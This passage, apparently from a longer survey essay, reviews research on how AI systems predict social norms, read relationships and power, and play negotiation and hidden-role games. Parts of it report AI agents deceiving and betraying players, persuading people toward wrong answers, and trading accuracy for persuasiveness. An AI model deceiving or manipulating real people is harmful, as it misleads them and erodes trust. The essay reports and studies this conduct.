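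Post-training can also make language models worse at predicting what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that newer base models match human behaviour better than older ones, but that post-training makes the match worse. The effect is largest in experiments on reasoning and language. This is probably because base models learn to predict the mistakes in human writing, while post-training rewards correct answers even where most people would answer wrongly.

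*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and versions of them with further training predicted more than 10,000 decisions people made in multi-round bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games. The base models predicted better in nearly ten comparisons for every one in which they did worse, though this ratio doesn't show how large the differences were.

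The further-trained models did better at predicting one-off games, choices between lotteries and the first round of the longer games. In these cases, people's behaviour is closer to textbook advice. In later rounds, they return favours and punish opponents who treated them badly, even when the textbook advice is to take the money. The five colleagues choosing a supplier have exchanged favours and held grudges for years, so a base model might predict their vote better than the assistant developers made from it.

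## How well do AI systems read norms, status and relationships?

Researchers usually test how well an AI system reads people by asking it what people think, feel or do, and comparing its answers with those people's own answers. Language models have done best at predicting what Americans on average find appropriate, which they do better than almost everyone. They are much less reliable at telling who has power over whom in a film scene.

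### Laughing at a job interview

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In May 2025, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

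GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the average than that. Participants could give only whole numbers, but GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the participants when the researchers rounded its estimates too. Three other models took the same test in August 2025. With rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

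The comparison is uneven because the models had to estimate the average rating, while the people gave their own views. Suppose the average rating for a scenario is 6 and someone rates it 9. This counts as a 3-point error, even if that person knows that most people are stricter. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the mean error will be 1.6 points even if every participant knows the exact average.

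Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but think the comparison is meaningful, because someone who rates an act's appropriateness is mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, even considers the test biased in people's favour, since people's answers define what is correct. But this doesn't help an individual participant with unusual views.

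In 2026, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reported a fairer comparison, in which 320 people and six models all estimated the average ratings for the same 555 scenarios. The models still clearly beat the average person. People often gave extreme ratings even when asked to estimate an average, so their errors came partly from estimating poorly and not just from having their own opinions.

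People's mistakes were at least different from one another, so averaging their estimates improved them dramatically. Averaging several models helped little, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If several forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* forecasts has a squared error of

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

times that of a single forecast. In the 2025 study, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the typical error by only 21%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. Four people with unrelated errors would halve theirs. The most accurate estimates in the 2026 study came from combining people with models.

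### Learning manners from text

Some theories of *embodied cognition* hold that people understand social situations from having been in them. According to the strongest versions, a system that has never sat in a church or been embarrassed on a bus shouldn't know what is appropriate in those places. Strimling and colleagues conclude that their results count against these versions. The results are compatible with more moderate versions, which allow people to learn from descriptions of other people's experiences.

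This seems right for knowledge of average opinion, although the models didn't learn from text alone. All four could process images, and their developers had trained them further on people's judgements of their answers. More importantly, the people who wrote the text had bodies and social lives. The results therefore suggest a learner can do without its own experience if enough people have written about theirs. They fit Cecilia Heyes's view that people pick up much of their social understanding from what other people say, but they don't show that children learn norms as language models do.

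The models' mistakes are weaker evidence that lived experience is necessary. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of hymns and prayers, but GPT-5 rated it too high. GPT-4.5 also rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, while Claude Sonnet 4 got it almost exactly right. Mumbling at the movies is more likely to be a shared blind spot. All four models rated it at least two points too low, perhaps because they missed that mumbling is the politest way to talk there.

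Household and restaurant tasks may expose more of these gaps. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested models on norms that matter when cleaning, tidying or serving. Even the strongest of these models struggled to apply them consistently, especially when the norms were unstated or in conflict.

Knowing a norm is also different from following it. Haggstrom quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with imperial China, where examinations promoted officials who could write convincing essays about Confucian ethics. The essays showed that candidates knew what the examiners wanted to hear, and the norms test shows roughly the same thing about a model.

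### Forecasting experiments

Predicting how people will react to something new is harder than predicting a familiar norm. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) tested this using 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. In a simple survey experiment, only some participants read a message, but all answer the same question. The message's effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

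The researchers gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, descriptions of imaginary respondents along with the messages and questions. GPT-4 predicted how each respondent would answer, and the researchers calculated the effects from those predictions as they would from real answers.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. GPT-4 can't simply have remembered the results, because the correlation was still high for experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended. In the *Nature* version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. As with norms, combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either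 alone.

However, the economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't detect this error. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the true effects. Those predictions would help a campaign choose the best message but mislead it about whether any message was worth the money. Researchers can correct for a consistent exaggeration by halving the predictions, but only if they know that the same exaggeration occurs in the kind of experiment they are planning.

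GPT-4 was also less accurate on a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though still about as accurate as groups of experts. Bickley adds that predicting a response isn't the same as understanding it.

The ability appeared quite suddenly, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Can Large Language Models Help Predict Results* reports forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation with the real effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. But newer models are not always better at predicting people. GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5 in the norms test. Training a model to be a good assistant can also make it worse at predicting how people behave in repeated games.

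Training a model on people's answers can improve its predictions of how people will respond. Researchers further trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, on responses from past social science experiments. Its predictions for experiments it hadn't seen matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than the original model's did.

### Averages and individuals

Most of these successes are predictions of averages, which language models are well suited to make. *From Fallback to Frontline* finds that models can predict a group's average opinion better than individual members of the group can. It attributes this partly to the models' estimates varying less than one person's would.

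The supplier vote depends on five particular people. Companies and researchers have tried to predict individuals with *digital twins*, language models given a lot of information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared twins with the people they modelled in 19 studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Gupta reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (September 2026) that digital twins still didn't reproduce the views of the individuals they were modelled on.

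Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result. They had an AI system interview about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then gave a language model the transcript of each interview and had it answer a long-running survey of social attitudes as that person. Because people don't answer such a survey exactly the same way twice, the researchers also had the participants retake it two weeks later. The model matched participants' original answers 85% as well as the participants themselves did.

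The kind of question may explain much of the difference. Someone who talks about their life for two hours will probably reveal their politics and religion, which help predict many other attitudes, but is less likely to reveal how they would react to a specific message in an experiment. A model that had read all of Dev's emails might predict his general view of expensive suppliers quite well, but fail to predict how he will vote after an argument with Ana that morning.

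Accuracy about individuals matters less to a researcher who only wants to know what a population thinks, but simulated respondents can still mislead. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that language models sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable substitutes for people. They can get the average opinion right but hide disagreement, as a model would if it gave every simulated resident of a town a lukewarm opinion of a plan that half the town loves and half hates.

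### Who would say something?

People also predict what will happen after someone breaks a norm. If a man takes credit for a colleague's work, his sister may tell him off, his acquaintances may gossip and a stranger will probably do nothing. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, make the same predictions. They used 450 descriptions of people breaking norms, and at least three Americans rated each description.

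People's expectations depended heavily on how well the observer knew the culprit:

| Observer | Confronts the culprit | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 35% | 22% |
| Co-worker or acquaintance | 12.5% | 38% |
| Stranger | 8% | 60% |

The models expected more punishment than people did, predicting too much gossip and too many confrontations. Their predictions were least accurate for strangers, whom people mostly expect to do nothing. The strongest models predicted more inaction from strangers than from friends, but the smaller ones greatly exaggerated gossip. When asked what observers *should* do, the models tended to switch from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

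The models also underestimated the shame or guilt that people expect a culprit's close friends and relatives to feel. These feelings made up about 19% of the emotions people chose for them, but only 4% to 11% of those the models chose. A newcomer who relied on such a model might expect Ana's allies to attack anyone who criticised her, when some of them would just be embarrassed by her behaviour.

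Models with similar overall scores can err in different directions. Llama 4 Scout and Claude scored similarly at predicting strangers' reactions, but a moderator who used Llama would expect far more outrage. Llama caught 96% of the cases in which people expected a reaction, but 31% of the reactions it predicted were false alarms. Claude caught only 73% of those cases, and 20% of its predicted reactions were false alarms.

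Rai and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from text in which people write more about outrage than about letting things go, or that later training rewards clear condemnation. They tested only models with that later training, so they couldn't separate these explanations. They also compared the models with what people expect others to do. People often overestimate how much others will punish, so the models may be even further from what observers really do.

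### Power in film scenes

*The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of whether models can recognise power. It used 100 film scenes, 38 in French and 62 in Egyptian Arabic. Two native speakers independently labelled each scene for features including who had more power and how well the characters knew each other. The text-only models received the dialogue and summaries of the scene and the film so far.

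The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The human columns compare the two annotators with each other, and the model columns compare each model with the annotators.

| | French: people | French: Gemini 3.1 Pro | French: GPT-5.1 | Arabic: people | Arabic: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Arabic: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad type of relationship | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
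| How well they know each other | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Difference in social status | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Difference in power | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Gemini was nearly as good as a second person at recognising what kind of relationship two characters had. It was also fairly good at recognising status differences in the Egyptian films. Both models were much worse at judging power, but people didn't agree very well about it either.

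Low human agreement makes the test less precise, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. If there were only two equally common labels, one of which was correct, and the annotators made independent mistakes, agreement of 0.57 would mean that each annotator was right about 88% of the time. A model that was always right would then have an agreement of 0.75 with them, higher than their agreement with each other. Gemini's 0.32 would mean that it was right about 71% of the time. In Arabic, the same calculation gives 83% for people, 67% for Gemini and 59% for GPT-5.1.

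The real labels were more complicated than this, but a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Gemini's agreement with the French annotators on whether two characters had compatible goals was 0.70, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.65.

The calculation is also valid only if power has a correct label, which is sometimes doubtful. One film centred on an abusive father, and the annotators disagreed over whether he was exercising a parent's legitimate authority or coercing his family. Two annotators per scene are too few to show whether most viewers would agree with one of them. The annotators may also have had more information than the text-only models, since the researchers had added the film clips during their trials.

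The models tended to label both threats and rewards as legitimate authority. A model that mistakes the budget-holder's threats for ordinary management will miss that colleagues are giving way to dominance.

Models can also read too much into a phrase. Egyptians of different religions say *inshallah*, "God willing", but the models tended to infer a character's religion from such expressions. The annotators often left religion blank because they had too little evidence. In the Egyptian films, the text-only models' agreement with people about religion was between 0.19 and 0.53, compared with 0.85 between the annotators.

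### What someone else believes

When GPT-4 was new, researchers mainly tested theory of mind in language models with stories about false beliefs. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to GPT-4 and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a *faux pas*, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker probably didn't know, but tended not to give a definite answer without proof. In another test from 2024, three chatbots were better than people at choosing the most effective response to difficult social situations (Eric Dolan, *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, 2024).

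Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) found a more worrying gap between GPT-4o's inferences about what people know and its predictions of what they will do. In one of their stories, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that contains mould and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that shoppers in such stories didn't know about the problem, but when asked what the shopper would do next, it was right only about half the time. It seemed not to use its inference about the shopper's beliefs when making the prediction. Including its earlier answer in the prompt helped a good deal.

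By 2026, even a fairly small open model could solve the classic false-belief stories, so they are no longer much use for telling strong models from weak ones. Atif and colleagues' film scenes are harder. Annotators labelled whether they thought two characters' goals were compatible, and also whether each character thought so. They almost always agreed, with scores of 0.94 in French and 0.93 in Arabic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.61 and 0.49, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.32 and 0.17.

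The annotators agreed so well that this result can't be mainly a matter of taste. Some of their agreement may have come from a default answer for scenes with little evidence, which the models wouldn't have shared. The result is still probably the clearest sign in these studies that models from the past year could lose track of what one character thinks about another. The newcomer needs a similar skill, because Ben will vote with Erik if he believes they want the same thing, whether or not they do.

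### Friendships and code words

The film scenes had no labels for alliances, but Serina Chang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can predict who tends to befriend whom. They gave the models lists of imaginary people, with details such as age, gender, religion and political party, and asked which of them would be friends. The resulting networks looked realistic in several ways. For example, they had about the right number of friendships, and people with a friend in common were often friends themselves.

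However, the models greatly exaggerated how often people befriend those who share their politics. They gave politics more influence than any other characteristic, but its influence is much weaker in real networks. Real friends often meet because they sit next to each other, and they may not learn how the other votes for years. The study's design may have encouraged the exaggeration, because a model given only five facts about someone will put a lot of weight on each of them. A similar exaggeration could easily affect predictions about an office. A model told that two colleagues have different politics, but nothing about their history, might predict that they aren't friends even if they have lunch together every day.

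Groups also use language to keep outsiders from understanding them. Christine de Kock and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the slang of two extremist websites. General-purpose language models couldn't consistently recognise or explain it, but specialised prompts and further training on posts from the sites improved the results considerably.

Some code words are easy for a model because outsiders have often explained them. Many articles report, for example, that white supremacists use 88 to mean "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A term that a group invented last month has no such articles. Once outsiders explain it, the group has a reason to replace it, so a model that learned from older text will always be somewhat behind. A newcomer to an office has the same problem with its jokes, but can ask a colleague to explain them.

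### Watching instead of reading

People use movement to judge much of social life, such as whether two people are facing each other or just standing nearby. Kathy Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 image, video and language models on three-second clips of people doing everyday things together or separately. Viewers had rated the clips on several qualities, including whether the people in them were interacting. The researchers tried to predict these ratings from each model's activations.

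Image and video models predicted ratings of the physical scene well but ratings of the social interaction poorly. Language models predicted the social ratings better, using only captions that people had written for the clips. But the person who wrote "two women argue over a map" had already done most of the social perception, which makes the language models' result less impressive.

Garcia and Leyla Isik (2025) later found the same pattern when they asked people which of three clips was least like the others. Models that used captions matched people's judgements better than any ready-made video model did. Further training on those judgements closed the gap for one video model, so the earlier failure was probably due more to what video models had learned than to a basic inability to learn such judgements.

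Most of the models in these studies had simpler training than the latest general-purpose systems, which can watch a video and discuss it. The French and Egyptian films provide a rough check on one such system, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its agreement with people about power differences was 0.33 in French and 0.20 in Arabic when it had the video, almost the same as without it. Seeing the actors seemed to help more with visible characteristics such as age, where agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.74 in French and from 0.53 to 0.81 in Arabic.

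But the video version of Gemini gave complete answers for only 56% of the material, often skipping scenes with children, so the two versions weren't answering about the same scenes. The comparison therefore can't show whether newer models have closed the gap. It suggests that video input alone is not enough to make a model good at recognising power.

### Ninety societies

The success with American norms doesn't extend very well to the rest of the world. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario.

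All four models underestimated the differences between societies, by more than half on average. They were also poor at telling which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The average correlation between their estimates and the real pattern was between 0.23 and 0.33. Even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.90, because of random variation in the survey.

The second problem is more serious than the first. Someone who is unsure which societies are stricter should estimate small differences, because a large difference in the wrong direction is worse than none. With correlations this low, the models' squared errors would have been smallest if their estimates had varied about a quarter to a third as much as the real averages. The estimates varied nearly half as much, which was too much given how weakly they correlated with the real averages.

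The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour they find vulgar. Guidebooks, for example, are more likely to warn travellers about kissing in public than about reading a newspaper.

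Using the local language helped only a little. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When the researchers didn't name a society, the models' answers were closest to the ones they gave for the United States, or second closest in one case.

The survey's unrepresentative sample is unlikely to explain the models' poor results. The participants were mostly students and didn't represent their countries exactly. But in societies with enough students to check, the students' average ratings were almost identical to everyone's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates.

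An office also has its own norms, usually with no guidebook to them. A model advising the newcomer would have plenty of information about how American meetings usually go. To predict the supplier vote, it would also need information on how the five colleagues treat one another. Years of the group's emails and minutes could supply much of this, as the long interviews did for predicting survey answers. Without those records, the model would mostly be predicting how an average meeting would go.

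## How well do AI systems act among allies and rivals?

An AI system that takes part in a meeting has to predict how it will go, but also decide whom to support, keep its allies on side and work out who is misleading it, while everyone else does the same. Researchers mostly test this with games, because they know who won and which side each player was really on. A model that beats other models may have learned only how models behave, so its wins are little evidence of how well it can predict people.

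### CICERO

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers just before the First World War and compete for territory. They start out roughly equal, so nobody gets far without allies, and they negotiate in private before each turn. Then everyone submits their moves, and no rule makes them keep their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe CICERO, a system from Meta that played the game in English with people. On each turn, it went through roughly these steps:

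1. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose moves for itself that would do well against those predictions.
3. A language model wrote messages to fit the plan, including the moves that CICERO wanted the other player to make.
4. Filters removed messages that made no sense or would have harmed the plan.

The predictions had to allow for people who play well but not perfectly. CICERO used a model trained on human games to give each move a probability *h*, and estimated the move's value to the player, *v*. The predicted probability was then proportional to

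*h* × e^(*v*/λ)

where λ sets how far players follow habit rather than their own interests. Suppose people in Germany's position usually attack 20% of the time and hold back 80%, and attacking would be worth one point more. If λ is 10, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%, which is close to the habit. If λ is 0.5, it is 65%.

CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league against people who had not been told about it. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

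### How much did the talking help?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that CICERO owed its success to tactics, not negotiation. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of CICERO, only three of which could send messages. Copies that sent the most useful kind of message gained only about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide who wins) than copies that sent random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, copies playing as France gained 2.8 more than copies playing as Russia. This is good evidence that copies of CICERO have little need to talk to one another, but weaker evidence about games with people, who may well turn on a neighbour who sends them nonsense.

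The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each, all of whom knew that a bot was playing. CICERO filled the remaining seats. It won 20 of the games, including some against top players, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good.

The researchers measured persuasion by asking people to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. An attempt succeeded if the recipient then made a suggested move that had not been in their plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while CICERO succeeded in 10.9%. CICERO partly made up for this by sending people about three times as many messages as they received from one another.

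CICERO seems to have been a mediocre negotiator. But its tactics depended on a model of how people play, so even if it won purely through tactics, it did so partly by predicting its rivals.

### Hidden roles, with people at the table

Later research has mostly used games with secret teams. In Werewolf, a few players are wolves, and only they know who the wolves are. The wolves eliminate someone each night, and each day the whole group discusses whom to suspect and votes to eliminate one player. In Avalon, a secret evil minority tries to sabotage missions, so the good players have to keep them off the mission teams.

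Some of the reasoning in these games is closer to arithmetic than to mindreading. Suppose two of five Avalon players are evil. Alice and Bob go on one mission, Carol and Dave go on another, and both missions fail. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, is innocent and the other four are each 50% likely to be evil. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, found that two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed this.

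The researchers therefore built an agent in which a separate probability model, trained on more than 100,000 recorded games, does the calculation. The language model talks to the other players and reads the chat, but it only rates whether each player now seems more suspicious, less suspicious or about the same. In a controlled study with novice human players, the combined system won 67% of its games, and much of that success is due to the probability model. The agent always played on the good side, so it never had to deceive anyone.

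*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that plays Werewolf, watching people on video and answering through an animated face. Sixteen volunteers each played five games with four AI agents. Ten had played before and two didn't know the rules. The best agent won 46.8% of its games and the people won 45.2%, a gap of about one game in 80. The best agent was at least good at avoiding suspicion, since people voted to eliminate it in only 5% of games, compared with 88% for the simplest agent.

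It was worse at identifying the other players' roles. In seven-player games against other models, it identified 32.6% of roles correctly after the second discussion. At the start of a game, a villager who called every other player a villager would be right about a third of the time, because two of the other six are villagers. In the same series of tests, when GPT-4o agents played against one another, the wolves won 72% of games, which suggests that these agents were better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

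Neither study shows how such agents would do against experts. The AI program Libratus beat top professionals at poker in 2017, but it was designed to find a strategy that no opponent could exploit, so it had little need to read the people it was playing. Talking also could not help a player with a bad hand.

### Games between models

In the largest Werewolf study, *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 31,472 eight-player games among leading models from early 2026, with no human players. Wolves and villagers have different chances of winning, so a simple win rate would be misleading if some models were wolves more often than others. The researchers therefore estimated each model's contribution in each role.

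Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranked highest and did well on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning hurt their teams when they played the seer, who can secretly check whether someone is a wolf. The seer has to share what it learns without becoming the wolves' next target, much as someone in the supplier meeting might want to reveal a secret deal without exposing their source.

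The same models ranked differently at poker. GPT-5.2 won the most, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost money overall. Persuading a group apparently takes quite different skills from betting against one silent opponent, though both involve hidden information and bluffing.

Unlike players in a single game, office colleagues also remember one another from past dealings. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 games of Avalon in a row. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes for the next one. By game 20, they had praised some players far more than others in their notes. In the remaining games, the two most praised players got 46% more places on mission teams than the two least praised. Excluding places that players gave themselves, the gap was 38%.

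These reputations had little to do with character, because all five players were the same model under different names, and the computer dealt the roles at random. The notes described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. A player who happened to be good more often would therefore get more praise, but neither the praise nor their past roles would help predict their next role. An agent could still benefit from remembering how Bob behaves when he is evil. Some agents noticed the problem, and by game 35 they were warning one another not to rely on old partnerships.

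Ellawela also varied how long the models reasoned before acting. Evil players sometimes let early missions succeed to gain trust before sabotaging a later one. They did this in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 with low effort. More reasoning may make models better at timing a betrayal, though 12 games are too few to be sure.

More conversation and memory don't always help AI agents. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments by Huang and Xiao with Mafia, a game much like Werewolf. Groups of eight to 46 models were better at finding the hidden enemies when all the models spoke at once than when they were silent. Speaking in turn removed most of this advantage. In groups of 70, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than agents that read none. Groups that inherited strategy notes from 60 earlier generations also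 did worse than groups without notes.

### The accuser or the accusation

Winning a game doesn't show whether a model trusted the right players during it. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,224 messages from Werewolf games between models. In each message, one player accused or voiced suspicion of another. They then asked 40 versions of openly available models, playing as villagers, how suspicious they were of both players before the message, and how much the message changed that suspicion, from −3 (much less suspicious) to +3 (much more suspicious).

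When models already trusted the accuser, their suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 if the accuser was really a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf. Yang and colleagues conclude that models accept accusations from trusted players without considering that those players might be lying. This conclusion is a little harsh, because a model that wrongly trusts a wolf can't react differently unless something in the message reveals the wolf.

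How models treat accusers they distrust is more revealing, because an accusation from someone you distrust should make the accused look more innocent. Suppose two of the six other players are wolves, so each player has about a one-in-three chance of being a wolf before anyone speaks. Suppose also that wolves accuse only villagers, and that villagers who accuse someone pick a wolf half the time. If you are 80% sure that the accuser is a villager, the chance that the accused is a wolf rises to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If you are only 50% sure, it falls to 25%.

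On average, the models wrongly became slightly more suspicious of the accused even when they distrusted the accuser. The largest models did better. When they distrusted an accuser who was a wolf, their suspicion of the accused fell by 0.12 and their suspicion of the accuser rose by 0.47. The study didn't include the leading closed models, which may do better still.

The way wolves speak also gives some clues to their role. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on single statements from Chinese Werewolf games between models, after giving them a few labelled examples. The models correctly guessed whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This doesn't show that they detect lies better than people, who are right 54% of the time when judging whether strangers are lying. The models were guessing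 roles, and a wolf can tell the truth while a villager can be mistaken. The speakers were also machines.

### Does a senior model want to be senior?

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Emilio Barkett, adapts a classic experiment from expectation states theory, which explains why people defer to partners with higher status. Two language models separately rated how positive a film review was, then saw each other's ratings and could change their own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's.

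Barkett first used two copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and ran about 500 trials for each set of role labels. When the prompts described the copies as equals, one deferred in 42% of trials and the other in 44%. When the prompts called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the senior deferred in 24% of trials and the junior in 59%.

The prompts also stated whose judgement should take precedence, so the apparent status hierarchy seems to come mostly from the models following that instruction. Barkett interprets the result the same way. In an earlier pilot, where the models were given only different credentials and expertise, the gap between them was 6 percentage points and not statistically significant. The students in James Moore's experiment, by contrast, deferred to a partner from Stanford without being told to.

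Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older and weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and concluded that ability mattered more than labels.

| Labels | GPT-4.1-nano deferred | GPT-3.5-turbo deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano senior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo senior | 77% | 74% |

The labels did not make the weaker model keep its own ratings. But when the labels were equal, the two models' rates of deferring differed by only 2 points, and the weaker model should have deferred much more if ability were decisive. Both deferred more often than two copies of GPT-4.1-nano did, perhaps because different models disagree more often and so have more occasions to defer.

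None of this is evidence that the models sought status. A better test would let a model give up something it had other reasons to pursue, such as points for accuracy, to become or remain the senior partner. A model that only follows instructions should have no reason to make that trade.

### Networks of agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows how agents act when nobody assigns them sides or ranks. A person sets up each agent, which then posts and comments by itself. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares Moltbook's first six months with a similar period in 2008 on Reddit, a discussion site for people.

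Exchanges on Moltbook were mostly one-way, with many agents responding to a post and getting no answer, whereas Reddit users often replied to one another in turn. Moltbook's communities were also less distinct than Reddit's, and their discussions matched the communities' names less and less over time. Only a quarter of active accounts on Moltbook commented, but those that did averaged about 390 comments each, compared with about 62 on Reddit.

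AI agents on an older network, Chirper.ai, showed signs of forming relationships. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 32,000 of these agents, using data from 2023 and 2024. The agents were nearly twice as likely to follow similar agents as expected by chance, and they grew more like the agents they were connected to. They also followed one another back about as often as people do.

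The two studies measured different kinds of reciprocity. One looked at whether agents followed each other back, and the other at whether they kept up a conversation, which takes more effort. Every agent on Chirper.ai also had a memory of its past actions, while Moltbook's agents had whatever memory their owners gave them. An agent that can't remember who answered it can hardly return the favour later, even if it understands friendship well. Neither study examined who took whose side in a dispute, so neither shows whether the agents formed coalitions.

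### Changing people's minds

If predicting people well gives an AI system influence over them, a model should be more persuasive when it has more information about its listener. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. In the study, 19 language models tried to change the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain across 707 political issues.

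Tailoring the arguments to each person made only a small difference. Training models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and telling them which strategy to use increased it by up to 27%. With the best training, an average shift of 10 points would become about 15. The most effective methods worked largely by getting the models to include more information in the conversation, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

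Influence over strangers thus seems to depend more on having a lot to say than on understanding them. This may not hold for a model that has worked with the same colleagues for years and has learned, for example, that one of them always gives in when someone mentions delivery dates.

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans evolved to check both what they hear and who is saying it, because people would stop listening to others if doing so usually harmed them. But a quiz experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) suggests that these checks offer limited protection against being misled. More than 1,200 people took part, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers, which gave them a reason to be careful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still better than paid human persuaders at talking them into an answer, whether the answer was right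 or wrong. However, the quiz takers had little to check the claims against. They might be harder to persuade on a question they knew well, or when the same adviser had already misled them.

In the Diplomacy games, people marked 14.4% of messages from the AI, CICERO, as lies and only 7.1% of messages from other people, although CICERO seems to have broken its commitments less often. This suspicion may partly explain why CICERO persuaded so few of them. People were also poor at detecting one another's lies. They marked 162 of one another's messages as lies but caught only five of the 45 actual lies. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

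## Could a general AI do without these abilities?

An AI that misjudges who holds power in a film scene might still do most other mental work very well. Whether it would count as a general AI depends partly on the definition, and definitions differ in how they treat social skill.

### What the definitions require

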